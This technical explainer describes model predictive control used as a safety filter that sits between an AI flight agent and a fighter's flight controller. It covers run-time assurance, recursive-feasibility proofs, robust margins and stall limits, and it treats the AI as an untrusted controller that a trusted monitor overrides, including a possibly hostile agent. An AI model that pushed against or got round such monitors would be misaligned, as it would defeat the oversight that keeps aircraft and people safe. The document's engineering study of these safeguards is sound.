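# Model predictive control as a safety envelope for aircraft commanded by AI

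## From an AI's request to the aircraft's movement

In model predictive control (MPC), a computer predicts how a machine will move over a short horizon, finds the best inputs within the machine's limits, applies the first of them, and starts again from a new measurement. Engineers can also use MPC as a safety envelope between an aircraft and whatever commands it. It lets safe commands through and alters those that would break a limit. The idea has become practical since AI agents began to fly real fighters. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the US Air Force Test Pilot School put a third-party agent on its research jet and tested rules to hold autonomous aircraft within set limits. Nobody yet knows how to show, to the standard aviation expects, that a trained neural network will always fly safely. A smaller layer beneath the network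 may be easier to verify.

### The layers

Suppose a fighter is flying level at 200 metres per second, a little under 400 knots, when its AI agent requests a hard descending turn with 80 degrees of bank and a load factor of 5 g. Load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 in level flight. The request passes through two more pieces of software before the aircraft moves. First, a safety filter either passes it on unchanged or changes it as little as it can. Then the flight controller, conventional software of the kind that fly-by-wire aircraft have carried for decades, turns the result into positions for the control surfaces: ailerons to roll the aircraft, an elevator to pitch the nose, and a rudder to control yaw.

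Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a working chain from command to control surfaces on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Their safety filter does not use MPC. They designed it to supervise AI agents as well as human pilots, but a human pilot gave the commands in their tests. The pilot uses the stick to command a pitch rate and a roll rate. Software converts the pitch rate into a load factor, and the filter then issues a safe load factor and a safe roll rate. A Lockheed Martin module converts the safe load factor back into a pitch rate. Lower layers take this pitch rate, along with the safe roll rate directly from the filter, and work out the surface deflections.

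Agents differ in how much of the flying they do. In *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for training air-combat agents, the agent selects changes of up to 45 degrees in heading, 80 metres in height and 80 metres per second in speed, and a flight controller carries them out. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), the agent directly controls the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs of a simulated F-16. A coarse request leaves more of the work to software that engineers already know how to verify, but the filter must then predict how the flight controller will carry out the request.

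Military buyers have started to write this division into their specifications. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of briefing slides, assigns the primary flight functions ("flight autonomy") to the aircraft's manufacturer and the tactical functions ("mission autonomy") to a separate supplier. One stated aim is for new tactical software to have little effect on airworthiness.

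How often each layer runs depends on the machine, and the published figures come from very different ones. The agent that Pope and colleagues built acted 50 times a second, while a higher-level network chose ten times a second which of three specialised networks should fly. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) ran the controller on a spacecraft testbed at about 10 updates a second, and the filter took about a millisecond per update. According to NASA, engineers first proposed 50 or 100 updates a second for the Space Shuttle's flight controller, then settled on 25 to reduce the load on the computers. A reasonable assumption for an aircraft is that the agent issues ten to fifty requests a second and the flight controller runs at least as fast, which leaves the filter between 20 and 100 milliseconds to answer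 each request.

### The flight envelope

The flight envelope is the set of speeds, attitudes, loads, heights and positions within which the aircraft may fly. Its best-known limit is the stall, which occurs when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, exceeds a critical value. The airflow then separates from the wing's upper surface and lift falls. A tight turn requires extra lift, so an aircraft can stall well above its stalling speed in level flight. At 4 g, it stalls at twice that speed. Load-factor limits protect the structure and any people on board. The stall sets the minimum speed, and the strength of the airframe sets the maximum. There is also a minimum height and sometimes a maximum, and a geofence marks off airspace the aircraft may not enter. For their tests, Singletary and colleagues chose a load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, heights between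 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and a geofence. They left limits on angle of attack to future work, although the jet lost speed rapidly in some of the tests.

The quantities a safety filter limits respond to commands at different speeds. Load factor follows its command with a short lag, so Singletary and colleagues could simply cap the command. Position responds more slowly because the aircraft must roll before its heading changes, and its heading must change before its path bends away from a boundary. A filter therefore has to act long before the aircraft reaches the boundary.

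Limits also interact, as the example turn shows. In the simplified equations of motion that Singletary and colleagues used, the nose rises or falls at the rate

$$\dot\theta = \frac{g}{V}\,(N\cos\phi - \cos\theta),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $V$ the speed, $N$ the load factor, $\phi$ the bank angle and $\theta$ the angle of the nose above the horizon. At 80 degrees of bank and 5 g, the aircraft turns nearly 14 degrees a second and loses about 65 metres of height in ten seconds. Now suppose the limit is 4 g and the filter merely cuts the load factor to 4. Less of the lift points upwards, the nose drops more than twice as fast, and the loss in ten seconds grows to about 150 metres. With the floor 100 metres below, the cure for one breach would have caused another. A bank of about 77.5 degrees at 4 g restores the descent that the agent requested, at the price of a slower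 turn, about 11 degrees a second. To find that combination, the filter has to weigh both limits together over the seconds ahead.

Separate monitors, one for each limit, can miss such combinations. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) discusses a modular design that deals with the most urgent breach first, and notes that the aircraft might cross a geofence while avoiding the ground. The paper also distinguishes states that satisfy the limits now from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but braking cannot prevent the collision. Similarly, an aircraft can be above its altitude floor but descending too fast to stay above it. A filter therefore has to keep the aircraft within a control invariant set, which is a set of states where some allowed choice of inputs can keep it forever.

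### Moving the burden of proof

An agent like those Pope and colleagues built is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Safety is one more term in that reward. For the network that chose between the three specialists, a well-aimed shot at good range added up to 5 points a step, and flying near the minimum height of 1,000 feet subtracted about 4. Dropping below that height also lost the fight, so the agent had a strong incentive to stay above it, but these penalties could only discourage low flight, not prevent it. The team watched for opponents that drove their agents below the minimum height. They also gave the choosing network its own height penalty because risky switching between specialists could take the aircraft too low, even though each specialist had learned to avoid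 the ground.

Inspecting the network offers little help, because each specialist had a single hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, and no part of it corresponds to a rule such as "stay above 1,000 feet". Pope and colleagues also found that identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. The difference compounded 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. They dealt with it by truncating the networks' numerical inputs and outputs.

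Aviation lacks agreed assessment methods as well as sufficient testing. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) report in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the industry has no broadly accepted way to estimate how often a machine-learned component will fail, and no agreed way to show that developers built it with enough rigour.

Run-time assurance (RTA) avoids the problem by having a trusted monitor supervise the untrusted controller during operation and correct or replace its commands. Hobbs and colleagues argue that because the monitor's guarantee holds whatever the controller requests, verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. This saves a lot of work when developers retrain a network every few weeks. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself. If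 an agent constantly pushes against the limits, any flaw in the monitor has many more chances to cause harm.

Fenn and colleagues hold that engineers must assure the monitor to a higher level than the AI, supply it with trusted inputs, and show that no failure of the AI can disable the monitor. If the monitor uses readings already processed by the AI's software, that software needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. They add that a simple range check may not reveal whether an output is safe in context. For example, a 4 g pull is harmless at 20,000 feet with the wings level but may be fatal near the ground with the aircraft inverted.

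A filter can also disturb the controller above it. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) pairs a learned controller for a drone with a filter that, again, does not use MPC and alters commands only when they would break attitude limits. If the learning component does not account for the filter's changes, it responds to the resulting error as if the error were its own. It then corrects more strongly, and its parameters increase until they reach their bounds, which may weaken stability. The design addresses this by passing the filter's changes back to the model that the controller is meant to match.

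### Measure, predict, optimise, apply, repeat

An MPC layer handles the descending turn in a repeating cycle. It measures the aircraft's speed, attitude, height and position, then predicts where candidate sequences of roll rate and load factor would take the aircraft over the horizon. It optimises by searching the sequences that respect every limit for the one with the best score, and applies only the first step of that sequence. A fraction of a second later it measures again and repeats the calculation, so that the effects of gusts and prediction errors do not build up unnoticed.

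In ordinary MPC, the score rewards some goal, such as following a route. A predictive safety filter keeps the same cycle but changes the score, so the best sequence is the one whose first input is closest to the request. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) set out this scheme for learned controllers. If a safe sequence can begin with the request, the distance is zero and the filter passes the request unchanged. If the distance is greater than zero, the filter cannot verify the request as safe and overwrites it, as described in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021). In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues used such a filter to keep miniature racing cars on the track under both human drivers and a learned controller.

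Each predicted sequence must end in a terminal set, a control invariant set chosen in advance. A car's plan can end at a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circle in which it can loiter. The steps that the filter does not apply serve as an escape route. If the next calculation fails, the aircraft can fly the rest of the last good plan and still arrive somewhere safe.

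The cycle uses a dynamical-systems solver to compute how the aircraft's state will evolve from its equations of motion and a given series of inputs, and an optimisation solver to find the best inputs within the limits. Some safety filters run only one of these solvers in flight. The spacecraft filter of Abate and colleagues does no optimisation in the loop. At each update, it computes a box containing every state the craft could reach if it followed the request for a short time, given bounded disturbances. It then computes a series of such boxes for the backup controller. If all of these satisfy the limit and the last lies inside the terminal set, the filter passes the request. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The check takes only a millisecond because one simulation of a specially constructed equation yields the boxes. A filter based on a control barrier function, a measure of how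 far the state is from danger, can instead solve a small optimisation problem at each step without simulating the future, provided that engineers have worked out the safe set beforehand.

MPC needs both accurate prediction and reliable optimisation, which accounts for much of its difficulty. A perfect optimiser can still choose an unsafe input if the prediction is wrong, and a perfect prediction does not help if the optimiser stops too late or returns an answer that breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues also note that checking a simulation only at sampled moments does not strictly prove safety, since the path could leave the permitted region between samples. At 200 metres per second, ten samples a second leave gaps of 20 metres, which finer sampling or an added margin can cover.

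### What "highly assured" demands

Confidence in such a layer depends on five conditions. The first is that the model must be correct, or wrong by no more than a known margin. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees become invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model. On the X-62A, the filter never commanded a load factor beyond the limit, but the measured load factor exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the jet's response was more complicated than the simple lag in the model's equations.

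The filter's rule must be sound, meaning that from any state the filter treats as safe, it always leaves the aircraft in another such state. The code on the flight computer must carry out that rule correctly despite rounding. The filter must also respond in time. Abate and colleagues assumed that their filter's running time was negligible, which was reasonable when it used a hundredth of each update interval, but an optimisation over a long horizon may use most of the interval. Finally, the sensors must be trustworthy. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a ground-avoidance system that receives false attitude data from a failed navigation unit and so rolls the aircraft inverted and pulls it into the ground. Designers guard against this by checking that signals are still arriving and that their values are plausible.

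No single kind of evidence meets all five demands.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The rule is sound for the modelled aircraft | Whether the real aircraft, code, timing and sensors match the assumptions |
| Verified code | The program follows the rule, and in some cases finishes in time | Whether the model and the sensor data are right |
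| Simulation | Rule and program work together on a more detailed model | Whatever the simulator omits |
| Flight test | All five demands at once, in the conditions flown | Conditions that nobody flew |
| Service record | All five over years of ordinary use | Different filters, and AI commands where humans did the flying |
| Certification argument | The separate pieces of evidence fit together | Any gap in the evidence itself |

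### Bad decisions inside the limits

A filter that met all these demands would still protect only against the dangers its limits describe. It can stop a stall, but it will not alter a well-flown 3.9 g turn towards the wrong aircraft, because that turn breaks no limit. In *BVR Sim* the agent outputs four numbers. Three request changes of heading, height and speed, and the fourth decides whether to fire. A flight envelope has no limit that applies to the fourth. The filter can guard against running out of fuel or hitting another aircraft only if designers write fuel and traffic into the limits and supply trustworthy measurements of both.

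Designers can also add monitors at higher levels. Hobbs and colleagues describe nested monitors for uncrewed aircraft: one protects stability, another checks guidance commands, a third checks that waypoints are safe, and a fourth checks how the mission planner allots tasks. Each level is harder to monitor than the one below it, because a monitor needs a definition of "safe" that engineers can write down and compute. Aerodynamics provides such a definition for a stall, but no equation of motion defines a safe choice of target.

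## The proof that predictive control keeps the aircraft inside its limits

A predictive safety filter has a short mathematical proof for limits that engineers can write down, such as a minimum height. If the model of the aircraft is exact and the filter can find a safe plan now, it can find another at every later step, whatever the agent requests. No aircraft matches its model exactly, so much of the later theory is about preserving some form of the proof when the model is slightly wrong.

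### The problem solved at each step

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, an early version of the paper that introduced the filter, have it solve this problem at every control step:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0-u_{\text{req}}\|^2$$

subject to

$$x_0=x(k),\qquad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad x_i\in\mathbb X,\qquad u_i\in\mathbb U\quad(i=0,\dots,N-1),\qquad x_N\in\mathcal S_f.$$

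| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | Number of the current control step | One step every 0.1 s |
| $x(k)$ | State of the aircraft now | Attitude, position, height, roll rate, load factor |
| $u_{\text{req}}$ | The agent's request | Load factor 5, roll rate zero |
| $N$ | Number of steps in the plan | 40 steps, or 4 s |
| $u_i$ | Planned input $i$ steps ahead | Load factor 3 in half a second |
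| $x_i$ | Predicted state $i$ steps ahead | Height in half a second |
| $f$ | Model that gives the next state from the present state and input | The equations of motion over 0.1 s |
| $\mathbb X$ | States inside the flight envelope | Heights above the floor |
| $\mathbb U$ | Inputs the aircraft can carry out | Load factors from 0.2 to 4 |
| $\mathcal S_f$ | Terminal set | A clear level turn |

The double bars denote the size of a difference. Because roll rate and load factor have different units, designers must decide how many degrees per second of roll count as much as one g. Wabersich and Zeilinger minimise this size. Later papers often minimise its square, which has its minimum at the same point and suits optimisation solvers better.

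Only the first input, $u_0$, appears in the score. The other inputs just have to exist, to show that the aircraft can still escape after carrying out $u_0$.

A filter that considers only the present request may pass it in full and then have to correct the next one sharply, so that the commands chatter near a limit. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a survey by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, defines an ideal filter as one that keeps the total change to the requests as small as possible over the whole future. Nobody can build it, because the agent's future requests are unknown. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes a score that adds up the corrections over several steps. On a small quadrotor, this cut the average swing near the limits from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. With ten steps in the score, the inputs changed about four-fifths less rapidly than with one, though still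 more than twice as rapidly as without a filter. The method needs a forecast of what the controller will request, which the researchers obtained by simulating a simple linear controller. For an AI agent, the filter would have to run the neural network on each predicted state.

### Why there is always another plan

Recursive feasibility means that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof needs a terminal controller $\kappa_f$, a simple rule such as "hold this turn". From any state in the terminal set, the rule must give an input that the aircraft can carry out and that keeps it in the set. The terminal set must also lie inside the flight envelope.

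1. At step $k$, the solver finds inputs $u_0^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$. The states they lead to, $x_1^*,\dots,x_N^*$, stay inside the envelope, and the last one lies in the terminal set.
2. The aircraft carries out $u_0^*$. If the model is exact, it arrives at $x_1^*$.
3. At step $k+1$, take the old plan, drop the input already used, and add one from the terminal controller: $u_1^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*,\kappa_f(x_N^*)$.
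4. All but the last of these inputs come from the old plan, so the aircraft can carry them out, and the states they lead to are inside the envelope. That includes $x_N^*$, which used to be the end of the plan, because the terminal set lies inside the envelope.
5. The added input is allowed, and it leads to $f(x_N^*,\kappa_f(x_N^*))$, which is again in the terminal set because the terminal controller never leaves it.
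6. The new plan therefore meets every condition. The problem at step $k+1$ has at least one solution, and the same argument applies at step $k+2$ and at every step after that.

None of these steps depends on the agent's request, which affects only the score. A badly trained or even hostile agent can therefore change which safe plan the filter picks, but cannot leave the filter without one. The proof also doesn't require the solver to find the best plan. A safe but second-best plan interferes with the agent more than necessary but doesn't endanger the aircraft. However, engineers must switch the filter on in a state from which a safe plan exists, because the proof shows only that if there is a safe plan at one step, there will be one at the next.

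*Predictive control barrier functions* points out that the states from which the problem has a solution also form a safe set. This set contains every state from which the aircraft can reach the terminal set within $N$ steps without breaking a limit. Designers can therefore choose a small terminal set that they understand well and let the prediction extend it in flight. Computing a large safe set in advance becomes very hard beyond three or four state variables, and the X-62A model that Singletary and colleagues used has eight.

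### When a new solution does not arrive

The solver may run out of time even though a solution exists. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's original scheme, there may also be no full-length solution. Their terminal controller must keep the aircraft inside the envelope for ever, but unlike the one in the proof above, it may let the aircraft leave the terminal set. The extended plan might then end outside that set.

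If the filter found an $N$-step plan at the previous time step but cannot find one now, it looks for a plan with $N-1$ steps. The rest of the old plan solves this shorter problem, because it starts at the aircraft's current state and ends in the terminal set. After $j$ failures in a row, the filter plans over $N-j$ steps. After $N$ failures, the aircraft has reached the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over. With 40 steps of 0.1 seconds each, the filter has four seconds to find another full-length plan before that happens.

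Each shorter problem still gives the agent some influence, since the solver looks for the plan that starts closest to the agent's request. If the solver produces no plan, the flight computer can send the stored inputs one by one. This is just as safe if the model is exact, but if the model is slightly wrong, the errors add up because the stored inputs don't respond to where the aircraft has actually gone.

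### A place for the plan to end

*Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees*, by Schouwenaars, How and Feron, requires each plan to end in a loiter circle, because a fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover. The paper simulates a small aircraft that can fly at 2 to 4 metres per second, turn at up to 30 degrees a second and detect obstacles within 30 metres. It plans six seconds ahead. Without the loiter requirement, the aircraft flew into a dead end that was too narrow to turn round in. Each plan had avoided the obstacles it could detect, but after 17 seconds no feasible plan remained and it crashed. When each plan had to end in an obstacle-free circle to the left or right, the aircraft took another route and reached its goal in 33 seconds.

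They also considered allowing harder control during the escape than in ordinary flight. This would suit a fighter whose agent must stay below 4 g although the airframe can take more in an emergency. The aircraft then has more freedom in ordinary flight because a sharper turn is available if needed, but this leaves a gap in the formal argument. The rest of the old plan can still be flown, but its first steps may exceed the gentler limits that the next problem sets for the start of a plan. The solver may therefore find no solution even though a safe path exists, and the software must then fly the stored plan.

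Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* that if one lap of a circle is clear of obstacles, every later lap is too, so checking one lap is enough. Their drone had to stay between 50 and 120 metres from the ground in the Alps, and its tightest turn had a radius of 67 metres. They worked out in advance where on the map a circle of that radius would fit within those limits, and found room only over the flatter ground. A filter that relied on these circles would turn the drone back from a steep valley if the drone could not reach a clear circle within the filter's prediction horizon, even if it could have flown straight through.

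Fast aircraft need far more room. In a level turn at bank angle $\phi$, the load factor is $1/\cos\phi$ and the radius is $V^2/(g\tan\phi)$. At 200 metres per second, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres at 2 g and just over 1 kilometre at 4 g. A tight circle fits more easily into the available airspace, but its extra drag may slow the aircraft. The turn therefore belongs in the terminal set only if the engine can hold the speed.

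On the X-62A, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn to whichever side was shorter, and the terminal set was the set of states in which the turn was complete. Flying directly away from a single straight fence is safe for as long as the aircraft can fly, but inside a closed area that path would eventually reach the far side, whereas a circle would not. The X-62A's barrier-function filter simulated only this one turn, while an MPC filter can search for any escape that reaches the terminal set. The proof treats the aircraft as able to fly for ever, so unless the state includes fuel, the guarantee holds only until the tanks run low, and something else has to bring the aircraft home before then.

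### A dive towards the floor

Suppose an aircraft is 100 metres above its floor and sinking at 50 metres per second. It can accelerate upwards at 20 m/s², which requires a load factor of about 3 with the wings level. The agent requests no upward acceleration, so the descent would continue. The filter runs every half second and plans six steps, or three seconds, ahead. The terminal set is level flight at or above the floor, and the terminal controller holds the aircraft level.

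Stopping a descent at speed $v$ with acceleration $a$ uses a height of $v^2/2a$, which here is $50^2/40=62.5$ metres. Another half second of descent uses 25 metres and leaves 75, which is enough to stop. The filter therefore passes the request, because after one step as requested and five at full pull-up, the aircraft would be level 12.5 metres above the floor.

Half a second later the agent makes the same request. Granting it would leave the aircraft 50 metres above the floor, less than the 62.5 metres the pull-up needs, so no safe plan can begin with it. The filter instead makes the smallest change that leaves an escape, an upward acceleration of 10 m/s². Over the next half second, the aircraft descends 23.75 metres and its sink rate falls to 45 m/s. It has 51.25 metres left, exactly enough for two seconds at 20 m/s² and a final half second at 10 m/s². From then on the filter must follow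 that plan whatever the agent requests, and the aircraft levels out at the floor.

The filter did not pass the second request because of the terminal set. A filter that checked only the height one second ahead would have passed it, because the aircraft would still have been 25 metres above the floor at that point. The aircraft would then have had no way to stay above the floor.

Now suppose the aircraft is heavier than the model assumes and can accelerate upward at only 15 m/s². Stopping the descent takes 83.3 metres, but only 75 remain after the half second of descent that the filter permitted, so even an immediate full pull-up ends 8.3 metres below the floor. The filter makes the smallest change that its model allows, so it pulls up at only 10 m/s² for the next half second and then orders the full pull-up. As a result, the aircraft sinks to about 16 metres below the floor.

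The measurements match the predictions perfectly throughout the first second, because the aircraft has not yet needed to accelerate at more than 15 m/s², the most it can achieve. The error appears only when the escape begins, which is too late. The stored plan does not help either, because it assumes the same 20 m/s². Ordinary flight may seldom test the part of the model that matters most for safety.

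### Leaving room for error

In this example, the simplest remedy is to plan with 15 m/s² from the start. The pull-up then takes longer, so the filter needs a plan of eight steps instead of six. It changes the first request to an upward acceleration of 5 m/s², and the aircraft stays above its floor.

Robust MPC generalises this idea by adding a disturbance $w$ to the model, so that the next state is $f(x,u)+w$, and setting a bound on how large $w$ can be. The disturbance can stand for wind, errors in the model or a weaker response to commands. The filter must find a plan that keeps the aircraft inside its limits for every disturbance within the bound.

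A single prediction is no longer enough, so the filter surrounds it with a tube, a region that contains every state the aircraft might be in at each step. If the pull-up acceleration falls short by as much as 5 m/s², each half-second step can add up to 2.5 m/s to the sink rate, and the first step can add about 0.6 metres to the loss of height. After five steps, the tube extends 12.5 m/s and almost 16 metres from the plan. The whole tube has to stay inside the limits, so the filter tightens the limits on the plan at its centre, slightly for early steps and more for later ones.

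Feedback stops the tube from growing without end. In a typical scheme, the aircraft flies the planned input plus a correction proportional to its distance from the plan. If the correction shrinks an error by a factor $r$ at each step, and one step's disturbance can use up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a limit, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits $i$ steps ahead by

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,(1+r+\dots+r^{\,i-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-r^i}{1-r}.$$

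The proof of recursive feasibility requires exactly this much room. Suppose a disturbance pushes the aircraft off its predicted state by the full amount that $\varepsilon$ allows. With the correction, its path differs from the old plan by at most $r^i\varepsilon$ after $i$ more steps. The old plan left a margin of $\varepsilon_{i+1}$ at that point, but the new plan needs only $\varepsilon_i$ because the point is now one step nearer. The difference between the two margins is $r^i\varepsilon$, so the rest of the old plan, with corrections, still meets the limits with the new margins. The correcting rule only has to exist for the proof to hold; the filter need not run it, because it makes a new plan from the measured state at each step.

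A robust filter must also tighten the limits on the inputs. If a plan already uses the full pull-up, the aircraft can't pull up any harder to correct an error, so the filter plans with less than the full amount.

All these safety margins restrict what the agent may do. In the dive, a filter that plans with 15 m/s² lets the descent continue for only 0.33 seconds, while one that plans with 20 m/s² allows 0.75 seconds. If the aircraft can manage 20 m/s², a pull-up that starts 83.3 metres above the floor ends with 20.8 metres left that the agent could have used. At twice the sink rate, the agent loses four times as much height. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's test on a simulated pendulum, their settings tighten the limits by about 38 per cent at the end of a 20-step plan. The quadrotor in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* did not come close to its limits, partly because the uncertainty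 in its model was large.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that tightening the limits by any amount covers model errors up to some size. To estimate that size, they suggest running many simulations with different starting states and model parameters, and lowering the allowed error until every run respects the tightened limits. The error bound that engineers would rely on in flight therefore comes from sampled simulations, which can miss a rare bad case that a proof would cover.

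### Models learned from data

When engineers estimate a model from flight data, as they often do, they may be able to bound its error only with some probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore define safety as a probability of at least $p_{\mathcal S}$ that the system respects all its limits at every future step. A single violation at any step counts as a failure, so this definition is stricter than that of some safe-learning methods, which guarantee only that violations will be rare on average.

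They also constrain the plan to pass only through states and inputs where the data support the model well enough. In their test, a pendulum had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The initial data came only from around the bottom of the swing. The swing-up succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

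Neural networks can model more complicated machines, but it is harder to tell when their predictions are unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) train several networks on the same data. Each predicts the next state and how much random noise to expect. The filter then computes the share of the total uncertainty that comes from noise. This share is close to 1 where the networks agree and close to 0 where they disagree because there is too little data. The whole tube must stay where the share is above a threshold. Without such a rule, the solver may pick a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong, which the researchers say caused many of the failures of an earlier neural-network filter.

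They prove that their tube contains every state the system can reach if the networks have negligible average error wherever they agree and do not underestimate the noise. The proof also requires known bounds on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics can change. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, with these bounds given, the tube contained all of 100,000 simulated runs. The proof depends heavily on the assumption about agreement. Networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake, for example if every flight in the data had the same fuel load.

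The version they tested as a filter was simpler. It left out the feedback that limits the tube's growth and used a rougher way of computing the tube, because the required bounds are often unknown in practice. When it found no solution, it fell back on stored plans and softened limits. In simulations of a pendulum, the cart and a drone with 12 state variables, it broke limits less often than the earlier filter, and the agents learned their tasks about as well as without a filter. The team says the simplifications break the formal guarantees, so an aircraft designer who wants a learned model cannot yet get a filter from this work that is both proven and tested. They also list slow solving as a main limitation and leave real-time use to future work.

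### Limits that give way

A disturbance can still exceed the bound that a robust filter assumes. The optimization problem may then have no solution, so the filter returns no command when the aircraft most needs one. Soft constraints prevent this by letting the plan break a limit in exchange for a penalty in the objective. The soft version of a limit $c(x)\le 0$ is $c(x)\le\xi$, where the slack $\xi\ge 0$ measures how far the plan exceeds the limit.

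*Predictive control barrier functions* describes a two-stage method. The computer first finds the smallest total slack that allows a plan, then looks for the plan closest to the request that uses no more slack than that. When a fully safe plan exists, the slack is zero and the answer is the same as before. The limits on the inputs stay hard because slack can't increase how hard the aircraft is able to pull.

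In the dive with the weak pull-up, the original problem has no solution by 1.5 seconds. The aircraft is about 31 metres above the floor and sinking at 37.5 m/s, and even at 20 m/s² it would need 35 metres to stop descending. A soft filter would then command the strongest pull-up and keep the breach small.

Once the plan is allowed slack, the proof no longer shows that the aircraft will stay within its limits, and in the simplest version it doesn't show that the aircraft will return to them either. Moving the old plan forward by one step also carries its slack forward, so the total slack may never fall. Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this by making the limits slightly stricter for each later step of the plan. A breach three steps ahead then counts for less when it is two steps ahead, so the total shrinks. They also give the terminal set a control barrier function, which guides the aircraft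 back if the plan cannot reach the set in time. With both changes, they prove that the aircraft returns to the states from which the original filter works, as long as it did not start too far outside them and the model is correct from then on.

Whether this is good enough depends on what lies beyond the limit. A training floor at 1,000 feet can be soft because there is air beneath it, but the ground has to be a hard limit. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) uses both kinds for an airliner that has lost its engines. The study does not use MPC, but the choice between hard and soft limits is the same. The aircraft has to reach the landing zone within hard limits, but it may exceed a soft speed limit by a fixed total amount. From above roughly 22 metres, it could land safely only by using some of that allowance, so a filter that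 treated every limit as hard would have found no way to land from there.

### Close to the stall

A bound on the model's error is hardest to justify when the wing is near its maximum lift. Singletary and colleagues model the aircraft as a point with zero angle of attack and no sideslip, flying in still air. These simplifications are reasonable for a jet with plenty of speed, but the model can't represent a stall, which happens when the angle of attack is too high.

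The available load factor also depends on speed. An aircraft can pull at most $(V/V_s)^2$ g, where $V_s$ is its stalling speed in level flight. Accelerating upwards at 20 m/s² takes about 3 g, which requires about 1.74 times the stalling speed, while 15 m/s² requires about 1.59 times. An aircraft that can just reach 20 m/s² can therefore reach only 15 m/s² after losing about a tenth of its speed, the same error that took the aircraft through the floor in the dive. The X-62A model has no equation for airspeed. A filter that must work at low speed needs one, along with a believable estimate of the drag in a hard pull-up.

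Gusts also change the angle of attack more in slow flight. An upward gust of 5 metres per second raises it by about 1.4 degrees at an airspeed of 200 metres per second and by about 4 degrees at 70. A disturbance bound that is more than large enough for fast flight may therefore be too small for slow flight.

The assumption about feedback fails more fundamentally. Robust tightening assumes that feedback brings the aircraft back towards its plan. Below the critical angle, raising the nose increases lift, so the controller can correct for being too low by pulling harder. Beyond that angle, pulling harder reduces lift and increases the error. How the air separates from the wing and reattaches also depends on recent motion, so the present attitude and speed may not be enough to predict the next state. Learned models also have little data to train on here, because few flights collect data in a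 stall. A rule that restricts plans to conditions well covered by data would keep them out of this region, but it would help little if a gust put the aircraft there.

Sensor errors add to the uncertainty. Wabersich and colleagues assume in their survey that the filter receives the true state. In disturbed air at a high angle of attack, readings of airspeed and angle of attack are less reliable, so the tube would have to start with some width instead of at a single point.

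In practice, the limits should keep the aircraft well away from the stall. Arenas-Uribe, Gutierrez and Hoagg (2026), in *Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming*, include bounds on airspeed, roll angle and flight-path angle alongside altitude, geofence and obstacle limits. They combine these into a single control barrier function that has to hold along the whole prediction, and they tested the method in simulation with uncertain wind. The speed margin needed still depends on the aircraft and the gusts it may meet.

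Slow flight also limits the choice of terminal set. A level turn at 60 degrees of bank raises the stalling speed by 41 per cent, so an aircraft flying at 1.3 times its wings-level stalling speed cannot end its plan in such a turn. It needs either a gentler turn, which takes more room, or time to accelerate first. The quickest way to gain speed is to lower the nose, but an aircraft close to the floor may not have enough height to do that.

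## Computing the states from which the aircraft can still recover

The recoverable set contains only the states from which some allowed series of inputs respects every limit from then on. A state can be inside the permitted envelope but outside this set. For example, an aircraft 40 metres above its floor and sinking at 50 metres per second is still within its limits. If it can accelerate upwards at only 20 m/s², as in the earlier dive, it needs 62.5 metres to stop descending, so even an immediate full pull-up takes it through the floor one second later. At a sink rate of 100 metres per second, it cannot recover from any height less than 250 metres above the floor.

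The permitted envelope is usually not control invariant, meaning that from some states inside it, no sequence of control inputs can keep the aircraft inside. A safety guarantee must therefore be based on the recoverable set. An MPC filter tests one state at a time and doesn't compute the whole set. Other methods compute the set before the flight, or test a state by simulating a single manoeuvre.

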